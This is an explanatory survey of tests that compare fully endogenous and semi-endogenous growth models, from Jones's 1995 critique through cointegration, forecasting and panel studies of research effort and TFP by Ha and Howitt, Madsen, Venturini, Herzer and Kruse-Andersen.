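# Does growth depend on the level of research effort or on its growth? Tests of fully endogenous and semi-endogenous growth models

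## What do the rival theories say, and what did Jones show in 1995?

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises over time. Most economists attribute lasting growth in rich countries to better technology, since adding machines for an unchanged workforce brings smaller and smaller gains. They measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP, written A), which is output per unit of combined capital and labour. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, long the standard one, the growth of A is determined outside the model. Paul Romer and Robert Lucas launched endogenous growth theory in the 1980s to explain the growth of A by what people and firms do.

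The rival theories differ on how much research it takes to keep A growing at a steady rate. In fully endogenous models, it is enough to spend a constant share of the economy's resources on research. In semi-endogenous models, research effort must itself keep growing, and if it levels off, the growth rate of A falls toward zero. A research subsidy can therefore raise growth permanently in fully endogenous models but only temporarily in semi-endogenous ones. The difference also matters for forecasts in which AI multiplies research effort. Both kinds of model developed from an earlier model, which the economist Charles Jones rejected in 1995.

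### The first-generation models

Romer published the first of the ancestral models in 1990. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman followed in 1991, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt in 1992. In all three, firms pay for research because they hope to profit from an invention. The details differ (Romer's researchers invent new kinds of capital goods, Aghion and Howitt's improve existing products), but the core comes down to one line:

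g = δX

Here g is the growth rate of A, X is research effort (for now, the number of researchers), and δ is a constant that measures researchers' productivity. If researchers make up a share s of a workforce L, then g = δsL.

So a country that moves more of its people into research grows faster forever. A country with more people also grows faster forever, even at the same share s, which economists call a scale effect. This happens because any number of people can use an idea at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of a spreadsheet program. Its code has to be written only once for a million workers to use it, but those workers need a million computers. More researchers therefore mean more ideas for everyone.

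The models originally held the workforce constant, which hid the problem. If L grows by 1 percent a year and s is constant, g also grows by 1 percent a year. A 2 percent growth rate would then reach 4 percent in about seventy years and 8 percent in another seventy.

### Jones's test

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, proposed a test that needs very little econometrics. In some models, a lasting change in a variable causes a lasting change in growth. If such a model is right and growth has shown no large lasting change, then either the variable hasn't either, or something else has changed in just the way needed to cancel its effect.

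Jones started with the US growth record. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of income per head from 1880 to 1929, then extended to 1987, overestimates income per head in 1987 by only about 5 percent. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent from then to 1987.

Jones backed this up with a test for a unit root. A shock to a stationary series fades as the series returns to a fixed average, whereas a shock to a series with a unit root has a permanent effect. Jones easily rejected a unit root for US growth, where only about a quarter of a shock carried over into the following year. The results for fourteen other rich countries were less clear. Their growth rates had no unit root either, but in several of them, notably Japan, growth jumped after the Second World War and then drifted down.

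The number of US scientists and engineers in research and development, by contrast, rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987, and it also rose in France and Germany. Over roughly the same decades, TFP growth had no upward trend in any of the four countries, and in France and Japan it fell. Real research spending followed much the same pattern as the number of researchers. Pooling the countries on the grounds that ideas cross borders does not remove the discrepancy, since research effort rose in all four.

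In the same paper, Jones also rejected AK models, which attribute growth to capital accumulation, because a permanent increase in the investment rate raised growth for at most eight to ten years.

The evidence on growth is less precise than the trend line suggests, as Jones acknowledged. He estimated that average US growth changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.69 to +1.88 points, so the comparison cannot rule out a doubling of the growth rate.

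The rejection of first-generation research models holds because research effort rose so much. In these models, a fivefold rise in researchers should have raised growth from 1.8 percent to 9 percent, far above the top of the interval. Reconciling an AK model with the data requires a force that offset a modest rise in investment rates, but a first-generation research model requires one that offset an exponential rise in research effort, and Jones found no plausible candidate.

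The head counts also have weaknesses. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, pointed out that less than 1 percent of the workforce does research under the official definition. That definition is surely too narrow, and probably excluded people like the young Steve Jobs. Research has also become more formal, so part of the measured rise may be existing work that is newly counted as research. But even if such relabelling explained half of the fivefold rise, effort would still have grown two and a half times.

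### Two repairs, one equation

Jones proposed a revised model in a companion paper of the same year, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. He kept Romer's profit-seeking researchers but changed how existing knowledge contributes to new knowledge. According to the abstract in his publication list, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, long-run growth in the revised model depends only on factors that economists usually take as given, including population growth. Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom later reached the same result in different ways.

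Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Howitt (who had helped build one of the criticized models) repaired the theory in another way. In their models, a larger population creates more product lines because there are more people to start them. This product proliferation dilutes research, since the larger research force is spread over more lines. Each line has no more researchers than before, and their work does little to improve other products.

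Both repairs fit into one idea production function, an equation that gives the growth of knowledge from research effort and existing knowledge. Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt set it out in this form, though with other letters (σ for λ, and λ for δ):

g = δ (X/Q)^λ A^(φ−1), with Q = L^β

Q is the number of product lines, so X/Q is research effort per line. The exponent β measures how strongly a larger workforce dilutes that effort by adding lines. At β = 0 the number of lines does not depend on the workforce, and at β = 1 it rises in proportion to the workforce.

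The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. If two laboratories race for the same discovery, doubling research effort produces less than twice as many new ideas, so λ is below 1.

Most of the argument is about φ, the returns to knowledge. At φ = 1, the factor A^(φ−1) disappears, and a given effort per line yields the same percentage growth regardless of how much is already known. At φ = 0, a given effort adds the same absolute amount to A each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. Below 0, even the absolute amount shrinks, as it would if researchers had made the easy discoveries first. Between 0 and 1, existing knowledge helps researchers, but not enough to keep percentage growth constant.

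Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, sorted the models by φ and β, roughly as follows.

| Model | φ | β | Long-run growth of A follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation (Romer; Grossman and Helpman; Aghion and Howitt) | 1 | 0 | the level of research effort |
| Fully endogenous (Young; Peretto; Dinopoulos and Thompson; Howitt) | 1 | 1 | research effort as a share of the economy |
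| Semi-endogenous (Jones; Kortum; Segerstrom) | below 1 | 0 | the growth of research effort |
| Hybrid | below 1 | between 0 and 1 | the growth of research effort, less dilution |

The share in the second row is research intensity. One can measure it as researchers per worker or as research spending over GDP.

Jones (1998) observed in *Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?* that a larger population still raises the level of income per head in all of these models. Several of the papers have "without scale effects" in their titles, but their models remove only the effect of population size on the growth rate.

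### Long-run growth and the two exact values

Suppose that growth has settled at a constant rate. Then the right-hand side of the equation must be constant too, so the growth rates of its parts have to add up to zero. Write n for the growth of the workforce and g_X for the growth of research effort:

λ(g_X − βn) − (1−φ)g = 0

The share of people in research cannot rise for ever, so in the long run effort grows no faster than the workforce, and g_X = n. Solving for g gives

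g = λ(1−β)n/(1−φ)

With β = 0 this is λn/(1−φ), the semi-endogenous result. Long-run growth is proportional to workforce growth, n, and does not depend on s. If n is zero, growth eventually stops. A subsidy that raises s speeds up growth only temporarily, though it leaves A permanently higher than it would otherwise have been.

In the fully endogenous case the formula gives zero over zero, so we have to return to the equation before it. When φ = 1, the second term vanishes, and with g_X = n the equation becomes λ(1−β)n = 0. In an economy with a growing workforce, this holds only if β is exactly 1. If β is slightly below 1, product lines multiply more slowly than people, effort per line rises, and growth accelerates without limit, as in the first-generation models. If β is above 1, effort per line shrinks and the growth of A falls towards zero. The growth of A also falls towards zero if β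 = 1 but φ is below 1, because effort per line is constant while each percentage gain gets harder. Income then keeps rising only through the growing variety of products, which depends on population growth.

Jones has made this argument since 1998, and Ha and Howitt credit him with the name "double knife-edge". His handbook chapter *Growth and Ideas* (2005) calls the result very fragile. But semi-endogenous theory also requires an exact condition, that population grows in proportion to its size. Jones replied in 2021 that population growth is a historical fact that can be taken as given, and that people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. His reply is fair for the past but weaker for a century in which populations may stop growing.

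The knife-edge objection is also weaker over decades than over an infinite horizon. If φ = 1, λ = 1, n = 1 percent and β is 0.9 instead of 1, growth that starts at 2 percent a year reaches only 2.2 percent after a century. If β = 1, φ = 0.95 and the share of workers in research is constant, growth of 2 percent takes a thousand years to halve. A forecast for 2060 would therefore change little if either β or φ were slightly below 1.

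Jones similarly conceded in the handbook chapter that nothing in the evidence necessarily rules out φ = 0.95, and that the economics in that case cannot differ much from φ = 1. By his count, the research workforce of the G-5 (the United States, Japan, West Germany, Britain and France) grew about eightfold between 1950 and 1993. Without dilution (β = 0), and with λ = 1 and φ = 0.95, growth should have risen about sevenfold over those years, which is almost as far from the evidence as the first-generation prediction. Without dilution, φ = 0.95 fits the evidence only if λ is tiny, near 0.015, so that doubling research effort raises the flow of ideas by about 1 percent. Ha and Howitt remark in a footnote that with so small a λ the model approaches Solow's, in which technology arrives from outside. So anyone who thinks that research matters needs either a φ well below 1 or strong dilution to explain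 the evidence of 1995.

Jones took the first. In 2002 he addressed why, if long-run growth follows the workforce, US growth was so steady while research effort rose so much faster. Between 1950 and 1993 the number of G-5 researchers grew by 4.8 percent a year and employment by only 1.2 percent, because research intensity, the share of workers doing research, more than quadrupled. A steady rise in that share can keep growth constant for decades at a rate higher than the economy can sustain once the share levels off. In his accounting, rising research intensity and education explain about 80 percent of US growth over this period, and the growing workforce less than 20 percent. On this reading, the steady 1.8 percent growth of the past 125 years was above the long-run rate, and growth will slow at some point. Ha and Howitt object that the growth of research effort had already fallen by about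 two-thirds since the early 1950s, while TFP growth had not.

### One doubling of research effort

Suppose that A grows by 1 percent a year, and research effort then doubles once while the workforce stays the same. The number of product lines also stays the same, so dilution plays no part. If λ = 1, growth jumps to 2 percent in every version of the model, and its path after that depends on φ.

With φ = 1, growth stays at 2 percent. In a first-generation model, research effort is constant before and after the doubling. In a fully endogenous model, the doubling permanently raises research intensity to a new level.

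With φ = 0, effort had to grow by 1 percent a year to sustain growth of 1 percent before the doubling, and it keeps growing at that rate afterward. But A now rises faster, so each further percentage gain needs more effort, and growth falls back toward 1 percent. Half of the increase in growth is gone after about 40 years.

With φ = −2, effort must grow by 3 percent a year to sustain the same 1 percent, and half of the gain disappears after about 14 years. This is the more realistic of the two semi-endogenous cases, since Jones put φ at roughly −2 for the US economy as a whole if λ is 1.

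These times follow from the equation, which implies that outside the steady state the growth rate g changes at the proportional rate λg_X − (1−φ)g. For a doubling, the half-way time is therefore ln(1.5)/((1−φ)g*), or about 0.405/((1−φ)g*), where g* is the growth rate before the doubling. The gain wears off faster when φ is lower.

| φ | Growth after 40 years | A above its old path after 10 years | After 40 years | In the end |
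|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.5% | 49% | no limit |
| 0 | 1.5% | 9.5% | 33% | 100% |
| −2 | 1.2% | 8.0% | 19% | 26% |

The last column depends on r = λ/(1−φ), the long-run returns to research. Each 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises A by r percent, and doubling effort eventually multiplies A by 2^r. With φ = −2 and λ = 1, r is one third. Jones's 2002 accounting gives a similar figure more simply, by dividing TFP growth of 1.46 percent a year by research effort growth of 4.83 percent a year to get 0.30.

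After ten years, the three cases lie within two and a half percentage points of each other. A single bad recession could hide that difference, so economists need data series longer than a decade to estimate φ well.

### Cointegration

For long series the usual tool is cointegration. Take logarithms of the general equation:

ln g = ln δ + λ(ln X − β ln L) − (1−φ) ln A

Research effort, the workforce and A all drift upwards over time, and none of them returns to a fixed average. If Jones was right, growth does return to a fixed average, meaning that it is stationary. The combination on the right-hand side must then be stationary too, so the drifts in its components must cancel out. Two or more non-stationary series are cointegrated when some fixed combination of them is stationary, and economists take this as a sign of a lasting relation between them.

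In the fully endogenous case (φ = 1, β = 1), A drops out, and ln X − ln L must be stationary, so research intensity should fluctuate around a fixed average. In the semi-endogenous case (φ < 1, β = 0), L drops out, and ln A and ln X must be cointegrated, with A rising in the long run by r percent for each 1 percent rise in X. A hybrid model keeps all three series.

An economist can check each of these conditions with fifty years of data, but the check is weak when φ is not far below 1. With φ = 0 and growth of 1 percent, a departure from the long-run relation takes decades to fade, so in fifty annual observations it looks much like a permanent one.

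## Why did Ha and Howitt, and then Madsen, favour fully endogenous growth?

Jones's 1995 evidence counted against the first-generation models, but it could not distinguish between the two revised theories, semi-endogenous and fully endogenous growth, since both allow research effort to rise while growth stays flat. Ha and Howitt found a case where the two theories' predictions differ. In 2000 the number of researchers was still rising, but much more slowly than in the 1950s. Under semi-endogenous theory, this slowdown should have reduced TFP growth, but under fully endogenous theory it would do so only if research grew more slowly than the rest of the economy.

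### What steady growth requires

One can rewrite the proportional rate at which g changes in a semi-endogenous economy as

λg_X − (1−φ)g = (1−φ)(r g_X − g)

So TFP growth, g, always moves toward a target, r g_X. Ha and Howitt estimate r at 0.26 for the United States. At that value, if the growth of research effort falls from 7 percent a year to 2 percent, the target falls from 1.8 percent to 0.5 percent. TFP growth falls throughout if it starts above the target, but if it starts below, it rises until it meets the falling target and then declines. TFP growth can stay constant permanently only if the growth of research effort does too.

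Fully endogenous theory requires only that research intensity be stationary. Finding that it is stationary does not refute semi-endogenous theory, because research intensity is also constant in a semi-endogenous economy on its long-run path, as Herzer (2020) points out in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*. Evidence against semi-endogenous theory must therefore come from a lack of cointegration between A and X.

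### Fifty years of US trends

Ha and Howitt used three measures of research effort: the number of researchers in the G-5 countries, the number in the United States, and real US research spending divided by A. They divided spending by A because each further advance costs more as technology becomes more complex.

Ha and Howitt calculate that US TFP growth averaged 1.40 percent a year between 1950 and 2000. It trended down by 0.01 percentage points a year, a decline that is statistically indistinguishable from zero and disappears if the first observation is left out. Growth in the number of G-5 researchers averaged 4.73 percent a year and trended down by 0.14 points a year, falling by more than two-thirds over the whole period. Growth in the other two measures of effort slowed about as much. Smoothed TFP growth followed a U rather than an inverted U, falling until about 1975 and then rising.

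The slowdown in research effort was probably real. Ha and Howitt noted that the total number of US scientists and engineers hardly changed between 1993 and 1997, and that the college-age population shrank by 21 percent between 1980 and 2000.

Research spending, by contrast, stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP in every year from 1957 to 2000. This is the strongest single piece of evidence for fully endogenous theory. Other measures of research intensity fit the theory less well. The theory allows the number of product lines to follow anything that grows with the workforce in the long run, so Ha and Howitt tried seven ratios as measures of intensity. The p-values below give the chance of a result at least as strong if the ratio had no trend (third column) or had a unit root (fourth column).

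| Measure of research intensity | Trend per year, as % of average | p-value, no trend | p-value, unit root |
|---|---|---|---|
| US researchers per US worker | 1.32 | below 0.001 | 0.036 |
| G-5 researchers per US worker | 1.98 | below 0.001 | 0.010 |
| US researchers per worker, adjusted for education | 0.77 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| G-5 researchers per US worker, adjusted for education | 1.46 | below 0.001 | 0.004 |
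| Spending divided by A, per worker | 0.78 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Spending divided by A, per worker, adjusted for education | 0.22 | 0.447 | 0.009 |
| Spending as a share of GDP | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.006 |

Five of the seven ratios rose significantly. US researchers per worker rose each year by 1.32 percent of the ratio's average, and so roughly doubled over fifty years. If that ratio is the right measure and λ = 1, TFP growth should also have doubled, but it did not. Spending as a share of GDP rose much less because spending per researcher grew more slowly than output per worker. The trends therefore favour fully endogenous theory only if spending measures research effort better than the number of researchers does. Ha and Howitt claim only that at least some measures behave as the theory requires.

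### The cointegration tests

Ha and Howitt looked for cointegration between A and X using the Johansen test, whose trace statistic is larger when the evidence for cointegration is stronger. The statistic was 11.7 for G-5 researchers, 10.0 for US researchers and 12.8 for adjusted spending. Rejecting the hypothesis of no cointegration requires a value above 13.3 at the 10 percent level or 15.4 at the 5 percent level, so none of the three measures rejects it at either level. Dropping the years before 1965, 1970 or 1975 made no material difference.

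Research intensity is easier to test because the theory fixes the combination in advance, so one only has to test the ratio for a unit root. Ha and Howitt rejected a unit root for all seven ratios (last column of the table).

A ratio that doubled could still pass as stationary because the test equation contained a fixed average but no trend. A series that starts far below its average, climbs and then levels off can look like one that is returning to its average. Ha and Howitt offer this explanation for a similar series. But it does not reconcile the theory with the years of the climb, when TFP growth should have risen too. Herzer later also questioned the number of lags in these tests.

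They also tested the hybrid model, which requires a relation among research effort, the workforce and A, with β below 1. They found such a relation, clearly in six of nine versions and weakly in the three that use US researchers. But the estimates of β ran from 1.10 to 2.25, and the coefficient on ln A had the sign implied by φ above 1. Both results count against the hybrid model. The estimates of β also count somewhat against fully endogenous theory, since in three of the nine versions β is more than two standard errors above 1. Ha and Howitt reply that when φ is close to 1 and λ is small, the coefficient on ln A could take any value, so the results are consistent with φ = 1.

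### The forecasts

For the third comparison, Ha and Howitt fitted both models to data from 1953 up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, and then forecast TFP to the end of the century using the actual later values of research effort or intensity. They fitted each model in three ways, which gave twelve forecasts per model. The average error, in units close to a percent of TFP, was 8.51 for the semi-endogenous model and 4.35 for the fully endogenous one. The semi-endogenous model did worse in eleven of the twelve cases, each time because it predicted a slowdown while productivity growth was rising.

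This failure counts against the semi-endogenous model, but the comparison was not quite even. The semi-endogenous forecasts used the number of G-5 researchers, while the fully endogenous forecasts used research spending as a share of GDP. Each theory was therefore tested together with a particular measure, and the comparison doesn't show how well the fully endogenous model would have forecast from researchers per worker.

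The winning forecasts are also weaker evidence than the averages suggest. With λ = 1, the value Ha and Howitt estimated, moving research spending from 2.1 to 2.9 percent of GDP raises TFP growth only from about 1.2 to 1.7 percent. With so steady a ratio, the model predicts nearly constant growth, as would a model that ignored research altogether. Over the full sample, the standard error was 4.35 for the semi-endogenous model, 4.49 for the fully endogenous model and 4.67 for a straight line. When Ha and Howitt fixed r in advance, to give both models the same number of free parameters, the semi-endogenous figure rose to 4.63. So the forecasts are evidence against the predicted slowdown, but they provide little evidence on whether research intensity drives growth.

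### Defence research and slow transitions

Much US research in the 1950s and 1960s was on weapons and space flight. Many studies of productivity leave this research out, but Ha and Howitt included it. They argued that it made up over half of all research in some years, and that the modern computer and aircraft industries grew partly out of it.

The choice greatly affects the trends. Civilian research spending more than doubled as a share of GDP along its fitted trend, which fully endogenous theory cannot easily explain, and the growth rate of the number of civilian researchers shows no significant decline. Ha and Howitt concede that semi-endogenous theory would do better on these trends. Their other tests still went against semi-endogenous theory. They found no cointegration between TFP and civilian research effort, and the semi-endogenous forecast errors were again about twice as large as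 the fully endogenous ones. But they could now reject a unit root only for the three ratios based on spending. For the two based on researchers, the p-values were around 0.8.

Ha and Howitt also warn that failing to find cointegration does not prove that it is absent, and that the economy may have been in transition for the whole half-century. How plausible that is depends on φ. With φ = −2.8, one of their own estimates, and growth of 1.4 percent, half of any departure from the long-run relation fades in about 13 years, so fifty years of data should reveal the relation. With φ = 0, the test would probably miss it. But if r is 0.26, φ = 0 requires λ to be 0.26 as well, so doubling research effort would raise the flow of new ideas by only about a fifth. A defender of semi-endogenous theory who appeals to a slow transition must therefore also accept that much research is duplicated.

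Ha and Howitt answer that if the lags are that long, the theory's long-run predictions matter little for policy and nobody can test them with the available data. They seem right about the data, but their argument is not evidence that φ equals 1. The version they published in 2007 reaches the same conclusions on cointegration and forecasting.

### A century of OECD data

Fifty years of data from one country is limited evidence for choosing between theories of long-run growth. Madsen (2008), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, extended the tests to 21 OECD countries and to the years 1898–2004, using patents, trademarks and research spending as indicators of innovation and product variety.

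The cointegration results resembled those for the United States. According to Herzer, Madsen found strong evidence that research effort and product variety move together, but relatively weak evidence that TFP and research effort do. The coefficient linking effort to variety was always positive but only sometimes close to 1, the value that fully endogenous theory requires. When Madsen included all three series, the coefficients had the wrong signs for a hybrid model.

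A stable ratio of research to the economy could still be a coincidence, or a habit of firms and governments with no effect on growth. Madsen therefore also estimated an equation that sets the two theories directly against each other:

growth of A = c + ρ₁ ln(X/Q) + ρ₂ (growth of X)

In fully endogenous theory ρ₁ is positive, whereas in semi-endogenous theory ρ₁ is zero on the long-run path and ρ₂ equals r. In most of Madsen's regressions, the coefficient on research intensity was positive and significant, while the coefficient on the growth of research effort was insignificant or had the wrong sign.

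Herzer reads ρ₁ as an estimate of λ and describes most of Madsen's values as close to zero, typically below 0.04, which would mean that research hardly matters. But the coefficient in an equation for g should be λ times g, because in the idea production function the logarithm of g, not g itself, rises by λ for each unit of ln(X/Q). With growth of 2 percent a year, λ = 1 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.02 in yearly data and about 0.10 in five-year data. A value a little below 0.04 is therefore compatible with a substantial effect of research.

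The regression has a different limitation, which is that a rise in research intensity also speeds up growth in a semi-endogenous economy, and the effect can last for decades. A positive ρ₁ is therefore weaker evidence for fully endogenous growth than it looks, and the case depends mostly on the failure to find a positive ρ₂.

Madsen's results also supported fully endogenous theory less strongly across countries than over time, according to Saunoris and Payne (2011), in *An Empirical Note on R&D Growth Models with Regional Implications*. If research intensity sets each country's long-run growth, countries that devote a larger share of their resources to research should keep growing faster than the others. One reason they may not is that countries also benefit from research done abroad. Madsen found significant spillovers through imports of intermediate goods, between neighbouring countries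 and through other channels, so a country with low research intensity can still grow quickly by drawing on foreign research. These spillovers mean that the 21 countries are not independent tests of the theory, and that domestic intensity is not quite the right variable for it.

Saunoris and Payne repeated the US test for 1960–2007. As fully endogenous theory predicts, research spending moved roughly one for one with GDP in the long run, and the coefficient on A was not statistically significant. However, the standard error on that coefficient was above 1, so a moderate departure from φ = 1 would have been hard to detect.

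### Establishments and Asian economies

All these tests use the workforce or GDP as a proxy for the number of product lines. Laincz and Peretto (2006), in *Scale effects in endogenous growth theory*, used a closer proxy, the number of US establishments (individual places of business). Between 1964 and 2001 the number of establishments grew along with population and employment, while research staff per establishment had no long-run trend, as full dilution would imply. But an establishment can make many products, and the series begins after the rapid expansion of research in the 1950s and early 1960s, the period that is hardest to reconcile with the theory.

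In *Can Second-Generation Endogenous Growth Models Explain The Productivity Trends and Knowledge Production*, a 2009 working paper published in 2011, Ang and Madsen applied the tests to China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan for 1953–2006. They rejected a unit root in research intensity in 16 of 20 tests and found little evidence of cointegration between TFP and research effort. In their main regressions, doubling research spending as a share of GDP was associated with about 1.7 percentage points more TFP growth over five years, or a third of a point a year.

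The growth of research spending was significant in those regressions too, as semi-endogenous theory predicts. Ang and Madsen attribute this to economies still in transition, which is reasonable for countries growing so fast. But if we accept that explanation, a positive ρ₂ can no longer count against fully endogenous theory. They also estimated φ directly from patents and found values very close to 1. This result comes partly from their method, because they built the stock of ideas by adding up past patent applications, and when applications grow steadily, such a stock grows in proportion to them.

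The early data are the weakest part of the study. Ang and Madsen had to estimate the number of Chinese researchers for most years before 1978, partly from the number of science graduates. They filled in research data for South Korea before 1967 and Singapore before 1970 using the pattern in other Asian countries.

Even so, the results from the United States, the OECD and Asia all favoured fully endogenous growth, and they shaped how economists saw the dispute. *The decades-long dispute over scale effects in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2019), a survey of the theoretical models, still took the evidence to support fully endogenous growth without scale effects.

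## Why did later tests reach different answers?

Most of the studies that favoured fully endogenous growth used data for whole countries. Francesco Venturini instead used data for US manufacturing industries, and his three papers on them each favoured a different model.

### Three papers on US industries

Venturini (2012), in *Product variety, product quality, and evidence of endogenous growth*, studied twenty industries over 1975–2003. He modeled the number of patents in an industry as a function of its stock of past patents (his measure of A), its accumulated research spending and its output (a proxy for the number of product lines). His estimates of φ were close to 1, but in most regressions he could reject exactly 1. He could also usually reject both β = 0 and β = 1, so Herzer counts the paper as support for the hybrid model.

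Venturini himself concluded that fully endogenous models do better than semi-endogenous ones. *Product variety, product quality, and evidence of Schumpeterian endogenous growth* (Venturini 2011), a draft of the same paper from a year earlier, had concluded the reverse, especially for knowledge-intensive industries. If φ is slightly below 1, all of these readings are defensible, because it is hard to distinguish such an economy from one with φ = 1 with only a few decades of data.

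In *Looking into the black box of Schumpeterian growth theories*, Venturini (2012) compared equations in which new product lines dilute research with equations in which research gets harder as technology advances. The second type fitted data from twelve industries over 1975–1996 better. Research intensity had no significant effect on the patenting rate (new patents relative to the existing stock) once he added control variables. The estimates implied a φ between 0 and 1, but this is hard to compare with other estimates of φ because Venturini used a loose proxy for existing knowledge, the number of innovating firms relative to output or employment.

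In *The Long-Run Growth Effects of R&D Policy* (2017), Minniti and Venturini studied labour productivity growth in twenty industries over 1975–2000. A larger share of research workers in employment raised growth, but the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level once they accounted for research tax credits and federal funding. Employment growth, their proxy for population growth, had no significant effect. They estimated that raising the overall research tax credit from about 22.5 to 32.5 percent would raise annual productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points.

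Minniti and Venturini call this strong support for fully endogenous growth, but they concede that 25 years may be too short to tell a permanent effect from a temporary one. In a semi-endogenous economy, half of the extra growth from a doubling of research effort can take 14 to 40 years to fade. Their method also filters out whatever moves all industries together. This protects the estimates from booms and recessions, but it also removes growth in national research effort, which should drive growth in semi-endogenous theory if ideas cross between industries. An industry's own employment growth is a poor substitute, because an industry can expand simply by drawing workers from other industries.

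### Seventeen studies

In a 2022 paper, Herzer reviewed 17 studies that test the theories against each other. By his count, nine favour fully endogenous models, three support the hybrid, three fit none of the models, one finds evidence only against semi-endogenous growth, and one (Venturini's twelve-industry paper) supports semi-endogenous growth.

The nine studies are not fully independent of one another. Jakob Madsen wrote or co-wrote five, and eight use no data after 2007. Herzer also argues that each of the 17 studies has at least one serious flaw.

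One flaw is the use of patents to measure knowledge. The US stock of patent applications grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1980 and 2014. If that stock measured A, output per worker should have grown by about 4.3 percent a year, but it grew by 1.6 percent. This strong objection applies to both of Venturini's patent papers and to Ang and Madsen's estimate of φ.

Herzer also objects that some researcher counts are partly interpolated. Ha and Howitt cite a source that covers only 1979–1997, with gaps, and a longer US government series lacks eleven of the years between 1954 and 1982. For India, one study had counts only every ten years between 1950 and 1990. Errors in X can hide a true relation between X and A, and so bias tests against semi-endogenous theory. But an interpolated series matches the true value in each observed year, so errors cannot grow large over gaps of one to four years.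 The objection therefore seems weaker for the United States than for India.

The objection about lags is more damaging. The usual unit root test relates the yearly change in a series to its previous level, and adds a few past changes (the lags) to allow for momentum. With too few lags, momentum can look like a return to the average. Herzer tried this test on Jones's data for the share of US workers doing research, which roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. The share looked stationary with one lag, the number chosen by standard selection rules, but not with four. The four-lag result alone proves little, because extra lags also make it harder to reject a unit root that isn't there. Still, a test that classifies a tripling ratio as stationary is not good evidence for fully endogenous growth.

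A related problem affects Madsen's regression of TFP growth on research intensity and the growth of research effort. If A and X are cointegrated, TFP growth also depends on how far A is from its long-run relation with X. Omitting this gap can push the coefficient on the growth of research effort towards zero, and the case against semi-endogenous theory depended heavily on that coefficient. But Herzer acknowledges that Madsen found little cointegration between A and X, in which case there is no gap to include.

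Finally, most of the studies measure research effort by spending, adjusted for inflation with a general price index for lack of one specific to research. This could obscure the relation between A and X. It does not affect Ha and Howitt's best measure, research spending as a share of GDP, because the price index cancels out of the ratio.

### Herzer's own tests

Herzer then ran new tests, measuring knowledge by TFP and research effort by uninterpolated counts of researchers. He used 34 annual observations for the United States, from 1981 to 2014, and 500 observations for 19 other OECD countries.

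The share of researchers in employment rose in all twenty countries, while TFP growth showed no lasting increase in any. Herzer could not reject a unit root in the research share for the United States or for the panel of other countries. Full dilution would require researchers and employment to be cointegrated, but he found no cointegration between them. He did find it between TFP and researchers (p-values between 0.01 and 0.02 in the main US tests). These results all favour semi-endogenous growth.

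The evidence against fully endogenous theory depends on how research effort is measured, since Ha and Howitt had already found that researchers per worker rose while research spending as a share of GDP barely changed. When Herzer measured effort by deflated spending, he found support for neither theory. He blames the price index, which is plausible, but it means that his positive result depends on measuring effort by the number of researchers.

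Another weakness of the US evidence for cointegration is that two series that both grow at nearly constant rates will look cointegrated even if nothing connects them. The panel is more convincing on this point because Herzer subtracted the average across countries in each year. After that adjustment, TFP still grew faster in countries where the number of researchers grew faster. But the panel includes countries that were catching up, such as South Korea, Poland and Turkey, and they may have expanded research and adopted foreign technology at the same time.

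| | United States | 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|
| r, long-run returns to research | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Share of a gap that closes each year | 34% | 7% |
| Herzer's estimate of φ | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Herzer's estimate of λ | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| φ implied by r if λ = 1 | −1.7 | −5.0 |

The estimates of r are more useful than those of φ and λ. To get φ, Herzer estimated how quickly TFP returns to its long-run relation with research and set that speed equal to 1−φ. But in the idea production function the speed is (1−φ)g, where g is the TFP growth rate, because a 1 percent rise in existing knowledge lowers the growth rate by 1−φ percent of its value. With φ = 0.66 and TFP growth of 1 percent a year, about a third of one percent of a gap would close each year, which is a hundredth of the speed Herzer estimated for the US.

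Converting the US estimates correctly, again with growth of 1 percent, gives φ of about −33 and λ of about 13, which is impossible because λ cannot exceed 1. The US estimates probably reflect recessions, since TFP drops in a slump and recovers within a few years. The panel estimates convert to φ of about −6 and λ of about 1.2, which is close to the possible range. So Herzer's φ of 0.93 should not be taken as evidence that growth is nearly fully endogenous. His estimates of r point to a φ well below zero unless research is heavily duplicated.

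### One model that contains the others

Peter Kruse-Andersen, of the University of Copenhagen, built a general model that includes the rival theories as special cases, so that one estimated relation can decide between them. Kruse-Andersen (2017), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, a discussion paper, tested it on US data for 1953–2014. The model implies cointegration between TFP, research intensity and employment. The general idea production function shows why these three series belong together. When growth is constant and φ is below 1, it becomes

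ln A = constant + r ln(X/L) + r(1−β) ln L

If there is no dilution, the two coefficients are equal. If there is partial dilution, the coefficient on employment is smaller. If φ = 1, the equation no longer holds, and the level of A has no lasting relation to the other two series.

Kruse-Andersen first found evidence against the fully endogenous model and for the semi-endogenous one. The published article of the same title, Kruse-Andersen (2023), extended the data to 2018 and again rejected the fully endogenous model, but it supports "other varieties including the semi-endogenous variety". This more cautious wording is justified because evidence for φ below 1 does not by itself rule out the hybrid.

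The article also found consistent signs of "fishing out", meaning that useful innovations become harder to achieve as technology advances. In the 2017 draft, Kruse-Andersen forecast that growth of US GDP per worker would eventually settle between zero and 1.1 percent a year. The long-run formula gives zero if the workforce stops growing.

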